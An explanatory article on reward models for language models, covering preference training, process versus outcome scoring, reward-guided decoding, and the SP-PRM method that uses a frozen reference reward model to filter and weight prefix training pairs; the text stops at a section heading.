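# Reference reward models: training a second reward model for consistent scores while keeping its agreement with human preferences

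## Reward models and the problem of scoring unfinished responses

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Engineers usually train one on human choices between two responses to the same prompt, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of response people prefer. The scores then stand in for human judgement where asking a person each time would be too slow or expensive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, trains the language model to maximise these scores. The scores can also steer a language model without changing its weights, by selecting among candidate texts during generation.

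This kind of steering often requires scores for incomplete responses, which ordinary reward models are not trained on. Engineers can train a second reward model to score them, but it may lose agreement with human judgement during training. One remedy is to use an existing reward model as a reference. This reference reward model stays unchanged while the second model trains, and its scores help determine what the second model learns from.

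### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of triples $(x, y^w, y^l)$: a prompt $x$, the response $y^w$ that a person preferred, and the response $y^l$ that the person rejected. HH-RLHF, a widely used set of dialogues that crowd workers judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, has about 112,000 of them for training. The reward model $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, scores both responses, and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

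$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^w,\,y^l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^w) - r_\theta(x,y^l)\big)\Big]$$

The difference between the two scores is the reward gap. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns that gap into the model's probability that a person would choose $y^w$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the triples.

| Reward gap | Probability that people choose $y^w$ | Loss on the pair |
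|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

A gap of −1, where the rejected response scores higher, gives a probability of 27% and a loss of 1.31. So the pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely separates have the most influence on training.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and its product as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. If every rejected response in the training pairs is obviously bad, the model may learn to recognise coarse faults of format and never learn anything about subtle untruths. The fit to human choices is also not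 especially close. The reward model that Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained on HH-RLHF in *ARGS* ranked 74.58% of validation pairs the way the crowd workers had.

A reward model is typically a language model with a new output layer, so it produces a number at every token (a word or a piece of one). Standard training applies the loss only to the number at the final token and, as Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, discards the others. This causes much of the trouble described below.

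### Outcome and process reward models

A model trained this way is an outcome reward model, which scores complete responses. A process reward model scores unfinished responses or single steps. The distinction became prominent in work on mathematics, when Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained the outcome model to predict whether a whole solution was correct, which a program could usually check from the final answer. For the process model, people marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, producing a training set of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. When each model was used to pick one solution out of many, the process model picked correct ones more often. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems in a representative subset of a hard mathematics test.

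Chat replies and summaries have no numbered steps and no answer key. For these, a process model has to score a prefix, which is the first part of a response cut off at some token. No one has 800,000 human labels for prefixes, but a process model doesn't strictly need them. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) separates the kind of reward model from the kind of supervision, since a process model can learn from data that label only the full response. The second model in the problem above also scores prefixes but learns from judgements of full responses.

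Papers differ on what a process score measures. Lightman and colleagues' labels record whether a step is correct and reasonable. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead treats the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. A false start that the rest of the text will correct scores low under the first definition but can score high under the second.

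### Reward-guided search

Reward-guided search generates text piece by piece, keeping the candidate pieces that a reward model scores highest. A language model generates the candidates, and its weights stay fixed. The size of the pieces makes a large practical difference.

Best-of-N sampling generates N complete responses, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. An outcome reward model suits this method because it only has to score finished text. However, each answer requires N full generations, and the user sees nothing until all of them are done.

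Another way to use the same effort is to select a response chunk by chunk. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, sample K continuations of M tokens each, score each one together with the text already accepted, keep the best, and repeat until the response ends. If the chunk is as long as the response, this is best-of-N. With shorter chunks, they reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates, and the user waits for M tokens instead of a full response. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result on HH-RLHF, where four candidates per 16-token chunk gave a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 over 256 tokens. This seems plausible, since a 256-token response then involves sixteen selections instead of one.

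ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, goes down to single tokens. At each position it takes the $k$ tokens that the language model rates most likely and gives each candidate $v$ the score

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid \text{text so far}) + w \cdot r(\text{text so far} + v)$$

where $\mathrm{LM}$ is the language model's own rating of the token and $w$ sets the weight of the reward. The greedy version appends the token with the highest total and moves on. With $k = 10$ and $w = 1.5$, average reward rose 19.56% over plain greedy generation, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the result as good or better in 64.33% of comparisons. The second number is the more informative one, because the reward model that measured the first had also guided the search.

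Chunk and token search both compare candidates before the response is complete, so they need a score for unfinished text. One option is to complete every candidate with the language model, score the completed versions with an outcome model, and discard the endings. *GenARM* (2024) notes that this substantially increases the computation needed for generation. With the ARGS settings of ten candidates per token and 128 tokens, a single reply would take 1,280 completions. Khanov and colleagues avoided this computation by applying a reward model trained on full responses directly to each partial text.

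### A response that opens badly and ends well

Suppose someone asks whether to worry because their dog has eaten a grape. Response A begins "Probably not, one grape sounds harmless", but the rest corrects this, since grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs, and advises phoning a vet now. Response B begins "Good question, it's wise to check", but then advises waiting a few days. Say the reward model scores the full responses 2 for A and −1 for B (the numbers are invented). The gap is 3, so the model predicts a 95% chance that people prefer A. If the scores after one sentence are −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the gap is −1 and the predicted chance is 27%.

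Best-of-N returns A. A search that selects after each sentence drops A after the first one, losing its warning about kidney failure. Later steps may still find a good way to continue B's opening, but only if the language model generates one.

The prefix scores in this example are a poor guide to where each text is heading, which is what matters for the search, although a person who saw only the two openings might well rank them the same way. Real prefix scores can be worse. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses can give prefixes any scores, because the loss doesn't include prefixes. In their extreme case, the model gives every prefix a score of zero and the full response the right score at the last token. This model fits the preference data perfectly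 but can't guide the search before the last token.

A trained network usually won't be that degenerate, but Nikulkov's measurements come close. Seven standard reward models were between 84% and 94% accurate on held-out pairs when they scored full responses, but only between 48% and 60% accurate when they scored the first halves of the same responses. Random guessing would get 50%. A different training objective raised the largest model's accuracy on the first halves from 60.1% to 88.9%, so they did contain usable evidence.

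Some good responses look doubtful midway. *PS-PPO* (2026) generated one solution to each problem in a mathematics benchmark, cut it at the halfway point, and sampled 32 new continuations from there. For 16.9% of the solutions that had originally ended correctly, fewer than 80% of the continuations succeeded. With the cut at three quarters, the share was 7.1%. Late recoveries are therefore a minority, but not a negligible one. The 80% threshold is demanding, since a partial solution counts as doubtful even if three in four continuations succeed. These figures don't carry over directly to dialogue, which has no answer key.

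### Labels that belong to the whole response

The obvious fix is to train a second reward model on prefixes. The difficulty is where its labels come from. Rashid and colleagues observe that people find incomplete texts hard to compare and that most preference datasets include no such comparisons. Their solution is to cut both responses of a pair at the same token $i$ and keep the original verdict, so that the Bradley-Terry loss applies at every length:

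$$\mathcal{L}^{i} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^w_{1:i}) - r_\theta(x, y^l_{1:i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of $y$. The prefix pair inherits its label from the full responses. In the grape example, this loss pushes the score of "Probably not, one grape sounds harmless" above that of "Good question, it's wise to check" because of a warning that appears in neither prefix.

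Rashid and colleagues state precisely how such oddities average out with enough data. Given unlimited preference data and a sufficiently flexible model, the gap between two prefix scores converts into the probability that a response with one opening beats a response with the other, which is a sensible thing to estimate. But a real dataset has only one or a few endings for each opening, and this can make the estimate misleading. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, gives an example with three comparisons. The best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two bad ones that have the same opening as the best. That opening has therefore lost two of its three comparisons, and the trained model gives it a probability of 1/3 of beating the mediocre opening, even though it leads to the best response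 available.

Mudgal and colleagues avoid inherited labels by training their prefix scorer to predict the average reward of the language model's own continuations. Rashid and colleagues object to this averaging too. An opening that is equally likely to lead to a response worth 6 or one worth −6 averages 0, so it scores below an opening that always leads to a 4. They consider this an error because the first opening could have led to the 6. Whether it is an error depends on how the response is continued. A search that keeps choosing well can get the 6, but a language model continuing without search gets the −6 half the time.

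In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) use inherited labels to train for what they call score consistency, which roughly means that the better-scoring of two full responses also scores at least as high at every prefix. They argue that training for this alone can damage the model's agreement with human judgement, and their method, SP-PRM, uses another reward model as a check.

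### The reference reward model and the reference policy

A frozen model still produces outputs, but training never updates its parameters. A reference reward model is a frozen reward model that already agrees well with human preferences. Its scores determine which prefix pairs the student reward model (the one in training) learns from and how much each pair counts.

RLHF has a frozen reference of its own, and the two are easy to confuse. In reinforcement learning the text generator goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$, and RLHF trains it to maximise

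$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new generator's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to its starting point, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This is meant to stop the generator from exploiting mistakes in the scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, uses a per-token KL penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

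The reference policy outputs token probabilities and constrains the training of the text generator, while the scorer $r$ stays fixed. A reference reward model outputs scores and constrains the training of another scorer, the student, without training a text generator. Once the student is trained, reward-guided search can run without the reference reward model. The notation is confusing because papers on reward-guided search, including Mudgal and colleagues', also write $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the frozen language model that proposes the candidates.

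## Score consistency and its conflict with human preferences

In the grape example, the search goes wrong because the scores for the two openings are in the opposite order to the scores for the full responses. Score consistency excludes such reversals. Xie and colleagues define it by comparing any two responses $y^1$ and $y^2$ to the same prompt $x$, with padding added to the shorter one so that both have $T$ tokens. A reward model $r$ is score-consistent if, for all such pairs and every length $i$ up to $T$,

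$$r(x,y^1) \ge r(x,y^2) \;\Rightarrow\; r(x,y^1_{1:i}) \ge r(x,y^2_{1:i})$$

So if one full response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. This must hold for all possible responses, including ones no language model would write.

Only the model's own scores appear in the definition. A reward model that gives rude replies higher scores than polite ones can be perfectly score-consistent, as long as its scores for the openings never reverse that order. Preference agreement, which is how often a model's ranking matches human judgement, is therefore a separate aim. (Xie and colleagues call it preference consistency.)

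### Why greedy search should find the best response

The argument for score consistency is a theorem about greedy search, which keeps the single highest-scoring candidate at each step. Suppose a reward model is score-consistent and $y^*$ is the response that it scores highest. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, greedy search with that model can generate $y^*$, whether it proceeds by tokens, chunks, sentences or whole responses. For tokens, the proof has four steps:

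1. By assumption, $y^*$ scores at least as high as every other response.
2. By score consistency, the first $i$ tokens of $y^*$ then score at least as high as the first $i$ tokens of any other response, for every $i$.
3. Suppose the search has already written the first $i-1$ tokens of $y^*$. Each candidate for the next token gives a prefix of $i$ tokens, and by step 2 none of these scores higher than $y^*_{1:i}$. So the search picks the next token of $y^*$.
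4. The search starts from an empty text, which is a prefix of $y^*$. Repeating step 3 from there produces all of $y^*$.

The proof for chunks is the same, but with $L$ tokens at a time instead of one. In the grape example, the proof fails at step 2 because the opening of the better response scores lower than that of the worse one.

The proof assumes that the search can choose among every token in the vocabulary, or every possible chunk, and that it chooses by reward alone. In practice, searches consider far fewer candidates. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the chunk search draws eight 30-token continuations for each text it has kept so far, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{150}$ such chunks. ARGS also adds the language model's score for each token to the reward, so it may not choose the token with the highest reward. The theorem concerns only the response that the reward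 model scores highest, which, as Xie and colleagues point out, may not be the one people prefer.

### A tie that sends the search the wrong way

Step 3 has a gap. It shows that no candidate scores higher than the next token of $y^*$, but another candidate can score the same. A small example shows why this matters. (Neither the example nor the general argument after it comes from the paper.) Suppose that every response has two tokens, each of which is A or B, and that the full responses score as follows:

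| Response | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

A score-consistent model must give the one-token prefixes A and B the same score. AA scores higher than BA, so A must score at least as high as B, but BB scores higher than AB, so B must also score at least as high as A. When the two prefixes tie, the definition holds for every pair of responses, so the theorem applies. But greedy search may break the tie by choosing B, and then the best response it can reach is BA, with a score of 6 instead of 10.

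Other rules for scoring a prefix do separate A from B, but they differ on which is better. One rule uses the expected final score, which Nikulkov trains prefix scores to predict. If the language model is equally likely to continue with either token, the expected score is 5 after A and 5.5 after B. Another rule uses the best score still reachable, which is 10 after A and 6 after B.

| Rule for scoring a prefix | A | B | Result of greedy search |
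|---|---|---|---|
| Score consistency | tie | tie | AA (10) or BA (6) |
| Expected final score | 5 | 5.5 | BA (6) |
| Best reachable score | 10 | 6 | AA (10) |

Rashid and colleagues (2025) argue that a prefix should get the best score reachable from it. Checking every completion of a prefix is infeasible, so they train for a local version of the rule, in which a prefix's score equals the highest score among its one-token extensions. If a model satisfied this rule exactly, greedy search over the whole vocabulary would always find the best response, even with ties, because tied prefixes would lead to equally good best responses. Yet such a model isn't score-consistent in the example, because it scores A above B although BB beats AB. Score consistency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for greedy search to succeed.

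The example generalises to any two prefixes A and B of the same length. Suppose a score-consistent model gives A a strictly higher score than B, and take any completion $a$ of A and any completion $b$ of B. If $b$ scored at least as high as $a$, score consistency would require B to score at least as high as A, which contradicts the assumption. So A can score strictly higher than B only if every completion of A scores higher than every completion of B.

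Real text hardly ever meets this condition. "Probably not, one grape sounds harmless" can lead to excellent or terrible advice, and so can "Good question, it's wise to check". Almost any opening can be continued into nonsense, and most poor openings can still lead to a good response. A model that satisfied the definition exactly would therefore have to give nearly all openings of the same length the same score, which would make it useless for search until the response was almost complete.

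It would then resemble the degenerate model that Rashid and colleagues described in 2024, in which every prefix scores zero. That model satisfies the definition of score consistency if all responses have the same length, because all of its prefixes tie. The definition therefore doesn't rule out the problem it was meant to solve.

Xie and colleagues call training with inherited labels training for score consistency, but it teaches the model a win rate, which is less strict and more useful. With enough data, as Rashid and colleagues showed, the gap between two prefix scores reflects how often responses that start with one prefix beat responses that start with the other. In the two-token example, suppose that all four responses are equally common and the higher-scoring one always wins. Responses that start with A then win two of the four possible comparisons with responses that start with B,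 so the trained model also gives A and B a tie. But if three quarters of the responses that start with A are AA, then A wins 75% of the time and the model learns a gap of about 1.1 in its favour. This model violates the definition of score consistency, since AB still loses to both BA and BB, but it leads the search to AA.

### Other meanings of consistency

Researchers also use "consistency" for properties unrelated to prefixes. One is giving about the same score to a response and to a paraphrase of it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in a standard test of reward models in 28 ways that should not change the correct ranking, such as rewording, adding typos or changing the format of an answer. A reward model they had trained in the usual way ranked 70.6% of the difficult chat pairs correctly before the changes and 54.1% after.

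They then trained a model to give paraphrases similar scores. It was more accurate on the altered chat pairs (57.7%) but less accurate on the originals (66.4%). Accuracy on the original pairs fell in all four categories of the test, by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. Giving paraphrases similar scores is a different property from score consistency, but here too, training for consistency reduced agreement with the preference labels. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests a related weakness by attaching phrases such as "Warning: This response may be harmful" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.

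Consistency can also concern how a reward model's scores depend on the prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two prompts with similar wording but different correct answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the other for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Response consistency means scoring the right answer to a prompt above the other prompt's answer. Instruction consistency means scoring an answer higher under its own prompt than under the other one.

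Reward models based on LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, were right 53.6% of the time on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, little better than guessing. Three of the researchers, voting by majority on 100 items, scored 82.8% and 81.7%. The models' poor result on instruction consistency isn't surprising, since the Bradley-Terry loss never compares scores across prompts, but their result on response consistency is more surprising because they are trained to rank two responses to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues' two techniques raised the results only to 57.3% and 54.1%.

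More recent reward models still have trouble with tests of this kind. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected four responses in different styles for each of 1,097 tasks and wrote prompts that each call for one of the styles. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one fits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best accuracy among 24 reward models was 69.97% when choosing between two responses, where random guessing would get 50%, and 49.27% when choosing among four, where it would get 25%.

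These tests all use complete responses, so a reward model could pass every one and still give arbitrary scores to a response that stops halfway.

### Three agreement rates

To find out how existing outcome models score prefixes, Xie and colleagues took pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and cut both responses in a pair at the same length. There are then three ways to rank the two prefixes. The reward model (RM) gives one ranking, and the inherited label gives another, which they treat as what score consistency (SC) requires. The last is human preference (HP), for which they used the verdicts of two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. An agreement rate is the share of pairs that two of these criteria rank the same way. With $h$ for the human score and $N$ for the number of pairs, the rates at length $i$ are

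$$\mathrm{AR}_{\text{RM-SC}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^w_{1:i}) > r(x,y^l_{1:i})\big]$$

$$\mathrm{AR}_{\text{SC-HP}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[h(x,y^w_{1:i}) > h(x,y^l_{1:i})\big]$$

$$\mathrm{AR}_{\text{RM-HP}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[r \text{ and } h \text{ order the two prefixes alike}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Since $y^w$ is the response that people preferred, the first two rates measure how often the prefix of $y^w$ gets the higher score.

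| Criteria compared | At 5 tokens | At 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and inherited label | 57% | 60% |
| Reward model and human proxy | over 65% | over 65% |
| Inherited label and human proxy | under 45% | under 65% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that outcome models lack score consistency, because they fall short of the 100% that a fully consistent model should reach in the first row. They also conclude that training for score consistency alone may make a model worse at processing meaning, since its training labels would often contradict human preference. The reward model agrees with the human proxy more often than the labels do, so they use a reward model as the check.

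The figures of 57% and 60% fit Nikulkov's similarly poor results for half-responses, but they should be compared with a maximum of about 75% rather than 100%. Score consistency is defined by the model's own ranking of the full responses, whereas the agreement rate uses the crowd workers' ranking. For the ARGS reward model, the two rankings differed on about a quarter of the full pairs. If its scores for prefixes always followed its own final ranking, the model would be fully consistent on all of these pairs but would match the inherited labels only about 75% of the time. With that maximum, 60% is about 40% of the way up from guessing (50%), compared with 20% if the maximum were 100%.

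*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compares partial scores with the same model's final scores, which is closer to the definition, and the results look much better. On 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a reward model based on DeBERTa (a small language model) had a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between partial and final scores of 0.42 after the first block of tokens and 0.84 after the third. Without ties, this means that the two sets of scores put 71% and 92% of pairs in the same order. However, if each prompt supplied one response, these pairs come from different prompts, and some prompts may get higher scores than others whatever the response is. A search has to compare continuations of the same prompt, which is probably harder. The third block may also be close to the end of the response, where a high correlation is easier to achieve.

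If the three rates at five tokens describe the same reward model, its ranking matches 57% of the labels, the proxy's ranking matches at most 45%, and the two rankings agree on 65% of pairs. This is possible only if, in at least 31% of pairs, neither ranks the prefix of $y^w$ higher. Taken at face value, this supports using a reward model to detect bad labels, because many of the labels it contradicts also fail to match the judge's verdict.

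### Why inherited labels are noisy

The crowd workers read both responses in full before choosing one, and their reason for preferring it could be anywhere in the text. If the reason comes after the cut, as in the grape example, the label the prefixes inherit is close to random.

We can roughly estimate how common this is. Suppose that a share $q$ of the prefix pairs already contains enough text to determine the label, and that the remaining labels are coin flips. A perfect judge of prefixes would then match $q + (1-q)/2$ of the labels, which is 65% when $q = 30\%$. The human proxy matched under 65% of labels at 50 tokens, so if it were a perfect judge, fewer than 30% of the pairs would be settled at that length. It surely isn't perfect, so the true share may be higher. The noise also depends on the dataset and where the responses are cut. Nikulkov's largest model, which was trained for this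 task, did far better than 65% on half-responses from a different dataset.

Errors by the crowd workers add to the noise. If a worker picked the wrong response, every prefix pair cut from those two responses gets the same wrong label. Cutting the responses in five places therefore produces five copies of the error, which don't cancel out.

However, some of the apparent noise comes from a difference between what inherited labels measure and what people judge. An inherited label is a forecast, since it records which response turned out better. A person who compares two prefixes will more likely judge the text in front of them. In the grape example, the forecast and that judgement favour different openings, and neither is a mistake. Nikulkov similarly distinguishes the expected final outcome from the intrinsic quality of a prefix.

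This weakens the argument that low agreement is a sign of damage. A search has to pick the opening that will lead to the better response, so a label can be useful to it even when a sensible reader of the two openings would prefer the other one.

Real data has few endings per opening, which is a more convincing reason to worry. When nothing in a prefix explains its label, a model can reduce its loss only by fitting incidental features. From the grape pair, it might learn that "Probably not" is a good way to start an answer. A model that learns many such associations will score prefixes by surface patterns, which helps neither forecasting nor agreement with people. Xie and colleagues also warn that training for score consistency alone can bias a model towards specific patterns. The agreement rates can't show whether this happens, because they describe the labels and the outcome models before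 any such training.

### Machine judges and tied openings

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, not people, judged the prefixes in these measurements. One reason to doubt that they are a good substitute here is that a language model and a reward model may agree because they share biases. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models are strongly biased towards formats such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. Human evaluators have such biases too, so shared biases would also raise a reward model's agreement with people. But they make agreement weaker evidence of semantic understanding than Xie and colleagues suggest. Format probably explains little at five tokens, where there's hardly room for a list, and may matter more at 50.

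The other reason is that there may not be a clear human preference to match. Rashid and colleagues warned that people find incomplete texts hard to compare. If most people would have no preference between "I'm not sure what you" and "What do you mean by", a firm verdict from GPT-4 isn't an estimate of human preference. Xie and colleagues include the prompt they used to have GPT-4 judge complete generations for HH-RLHF. In it, they note that answers may be incomplete and require GPT-4 to choose one unless the two are the same. They don't say whether they used the same prompt to measure the agreement rates. If they did, GPT-4 could not express indifference between two different openings.

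Ties are a separate problem, and they may explain why inherited labels agree with the human proxy less than 45% of the time at five tokens, when pure noise would give 50%. Many replies start with the same five tokens, such as "I'm sorry, but I", and under the formulas two identical openings have to tie. Without ties, the proxy would have to favour the opening of the worse response more often than not. This is also possible, for example if cautious openings look better than the full responses turn out to be.

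The rates treat such ties differently. $\mathrm{AR}_{\text{SC-HP}}$ has a strict "greater than" sign, so a tie counts as disagreement between the label and the proxy. In $\mathrm{AR}_{\text{RM-HP}}$, a tie counts as agreement, because the reward model and the proxy both rank the two openings equal. So identical openings lower one rate and raise the other. The table shows the effect when the verdicts on all other pairs are coin flips (the calculation isn't from the paper):

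| Share of identical openings | Inherited label and human proxy | Reward model and human proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 55% |
| 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 35% | 65% |

If 30% of pairs had identical openings, random guessing would produce a difference about as large as the one Xie and colleagues measured. The true share is probably lower. $\mathrm{AR}_{\text{RM-SC}}$ also counts ties as failures, so to reach 57% with 30% identical openings, a reward model would have to match the label on 81% of the remaining pairs. That isn't credible after five tokens, since the ARGS reward model reached only about 75% on complete responses. With 10% identical openings, it would need 63%, which is more plausible.

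If 10% of the pairs are ties, the 45% agreement between labels and proxy is what coin flips would give, and there's little sign that people prefer the openings of worse responses. The reward model would still have to agree with the proxy on 61% of the remaining pairs to reach 65% overall, so ties don't explain all of that agreement. Ties would also account for part of the 31% of pairs in which neither the model nor the proxy ranks the prefix of $y^w$ higher. The paper doesn't report the number of ties, so these figures only show what is possible.

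Identical openings do little harm in training. Two identical prefixes get the same score whatever the model's parameters are, so the pair adds a constant 0.69 to the loss and contributes no gradient. If ties explain most of the low rate at five tokens, training on the labels is less harmful than that rate suggests.

Identical prefixes should be rare at 50 tokens, so the rates there are easier to trust, but the conflict is also much smaller. The labels match the proxy on somewhat under 65% of pairs, and the reward model matches it on somewhat over 65%. Xie and colleagues don't give the exact difference in their text.

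## How a frozen reference model filters and weights training pairs

SP-PRM doesn't correct the inherited labels. It discards those that the reference reward model contradicts and gives the others unequal weights. The method needs human-labelled pairs of full responses and two existing reward models, one to train as the student and one to keep frozen as the reference. It has five steps:

1. Cut both responses of a pair at the same point, and let the two prefixes inherit the label.
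2. Score both prefixes with the reference.
3. Discard the prefix pair unless the reference scores the preferred response's prefix higher.
4. Give each remaining pair a weight that grows with the reference's reward gap.
5. Train the student on the remaining pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, multiplied by the weights.

In Xie and colleagues' dialogue experiments, the student starts as RM-Gemma-2B, an outcome reward model, and the reference is RM-Gemma-7B, a larger model from the same developer. Their Hugging Face model cards, *RM Gemma 2B* and *RM Gemma 7B*, list the same training data for both: about 250,000 pairs of full responses, of which 115,547 come from HH-RLHF. The reference is somewhat more accurate, ranking 72% of pairs correctly on a test set of helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, compared with 68% for the smaller model.

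### Where to cut the responses

Xie and colleagues describe two ways to choose the cuts. Token-level truncation cuts after every token, so two 100-token responses give 100 prefix pairs. If all 112,000 pairs in HH-RLHF were that long, they would give 11.2 million prefix pairs. Xie and colleagues estimate that engineers would have to use under 5% of the original data to keep the total manageable, and the student might then overfit. The 100 prefix pairs from one comparison share a label and most of their text, so they provide far less information than 100 separate comparisons.

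Stochastic sampling truncation instead cuts each pair of responses at random points. It draws a number $k$ uniformly between 0 and $2K$, then draws $k$ cutting points uniformly between 1 and the length of the longer response. Xie and colleagues set $K = 5$, so each comparison gives five prefix pairs on average and ten at most, however long the responses are. With datasets of equal size, random cuts gave slightly better results than cuts at every token in most of their tests.

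The dataset sizes in the paper don't quite fit this description. Xie and colleagues report getting 291,371 prefix pairs from 20% of the HH-RLHF training set. But a fifth of 112,000 comparisons is about 22,400, which would give about 112,000 prefix pairs at five cuts each and only 224,000 at the maximum of ten. They may have started from a larger version of HH-RLHF or made more cuts than they describe.

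The compute needed to cut responses at every token also depends on the type of model. Xie and colleagues count every prefix as a separate training sample, but with Gemma, a single pass over a full response can score all its prefixes, and training can apply the loss to all of them at once. This works because Gemma reads text from left to right, so its output at each token depends only on the text up to that point. It doesn't work for DeBERTa, which they use for summaries, because DeBERTa reads in both directions and its output at a token also depends on later text.

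Both methods spread the cuts evenly over the longer response. If that response has 100 tokens, only about 5% of the cuts fall within the first five, where the inherited labels are noisiest. If the shorter response has 40 tokens, about 60% of the cuts come after it has ended, so the student compares a finished response with an unfinished one. These comparisons are useful training for a search, which may also have to choose between finished and unfinished candidates.

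### The filter, the weight and the loss

Let $r_\phi$ be the reference and $r_\theta$ the student. For a cut after $i$ tokens, the reference's reward gap in favour of the preferred response is

$$\Delta_i = r_\phi(x, y^w_{1:i}) - r_\phi(x, y^l_{1:i})$$

A positive gap means that the reference ranks the two prefixes as the inherited label does. SP-PRM converts the size of the gap into a probability and then into an entropy:

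$$p_i = \sigma(|\Delta_i|), \qquad H_i = -\,p_i \log p_i - (1-p_i)\log(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the reference's ranking is right, according to the reference itself. The Shannon entropy $H_i$ measures how uncertain a two-way outcome with this probability is. It is highest for a coin flip and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. The weight of the prefix pair is

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1/H_i & \text{if } \Delta_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

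and the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP-PRM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^w_{1:i}) - r_\theta(x, y^l_{1:i})\big)\Big]$$

This is Rashid and colleagues' loss for inherited labels, multiplied by a weight. The filter's inequality is strict, so pairs with tied scores get a weight of zero. This removes pairs of identical openings, which had no effect on training anyway.

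Xie and colleagues justify the weight by noting that reward gaps grow with prefix length, because a longer prefix contains more information about the response. UltraRM-13B, a large reward model, reached 63% of its maximum gap after 15 tokens, while the much smaller DeBERTa needed 35 tokens to reach a comparable level. Dividing by the entropy therefore tends to give short prefixes less weight, and it also gives less weight to a pair of long prefixes if the reference model scores them almost equally.

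Suppose that four prefix pairs have reference gaps of +0.1, +1, +3 and −2. With natural logarithms, the calculation is as follows:

| Reference gap | $p$ | $H$ | $1/H$ | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.525 | 0.692 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 17% |
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 20% |
| +3 | 0.953 | 0.191 | 5.24 | 5.24 | 62% |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 2.74 | 0 | 0% |

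The third pair gets about 1.7 times as much weight as the first two together. The fourth would have gotten more weight than either of the first two, but the filter removes it because the reference model contradicts its label.

A pair's influence on training depends on the student's own gap as well as the pair's weight, because the Bradley-Terry loss has little effect on pairs that the student already separates well. If the student's gap is $g$, the loss pushes it upwards with a strength of $w_i\,\sigma(-g)$. When the student starts with a gap of zero on all three remaining pairs, the third pair provides 62% of the total push. When the student's gaps equal the reference's, the third pair provides only 18%, compared with 6% if all three pairs had equal weights. Both Gemma models learned from the same data, so the second case may be closer to what happens in the dialogue experiments. In that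 case, the weights partly offset the loss function's usual emphasis on difficult pairs but don't reverse it.

### Small gaps, large gaps and the scale of the scores

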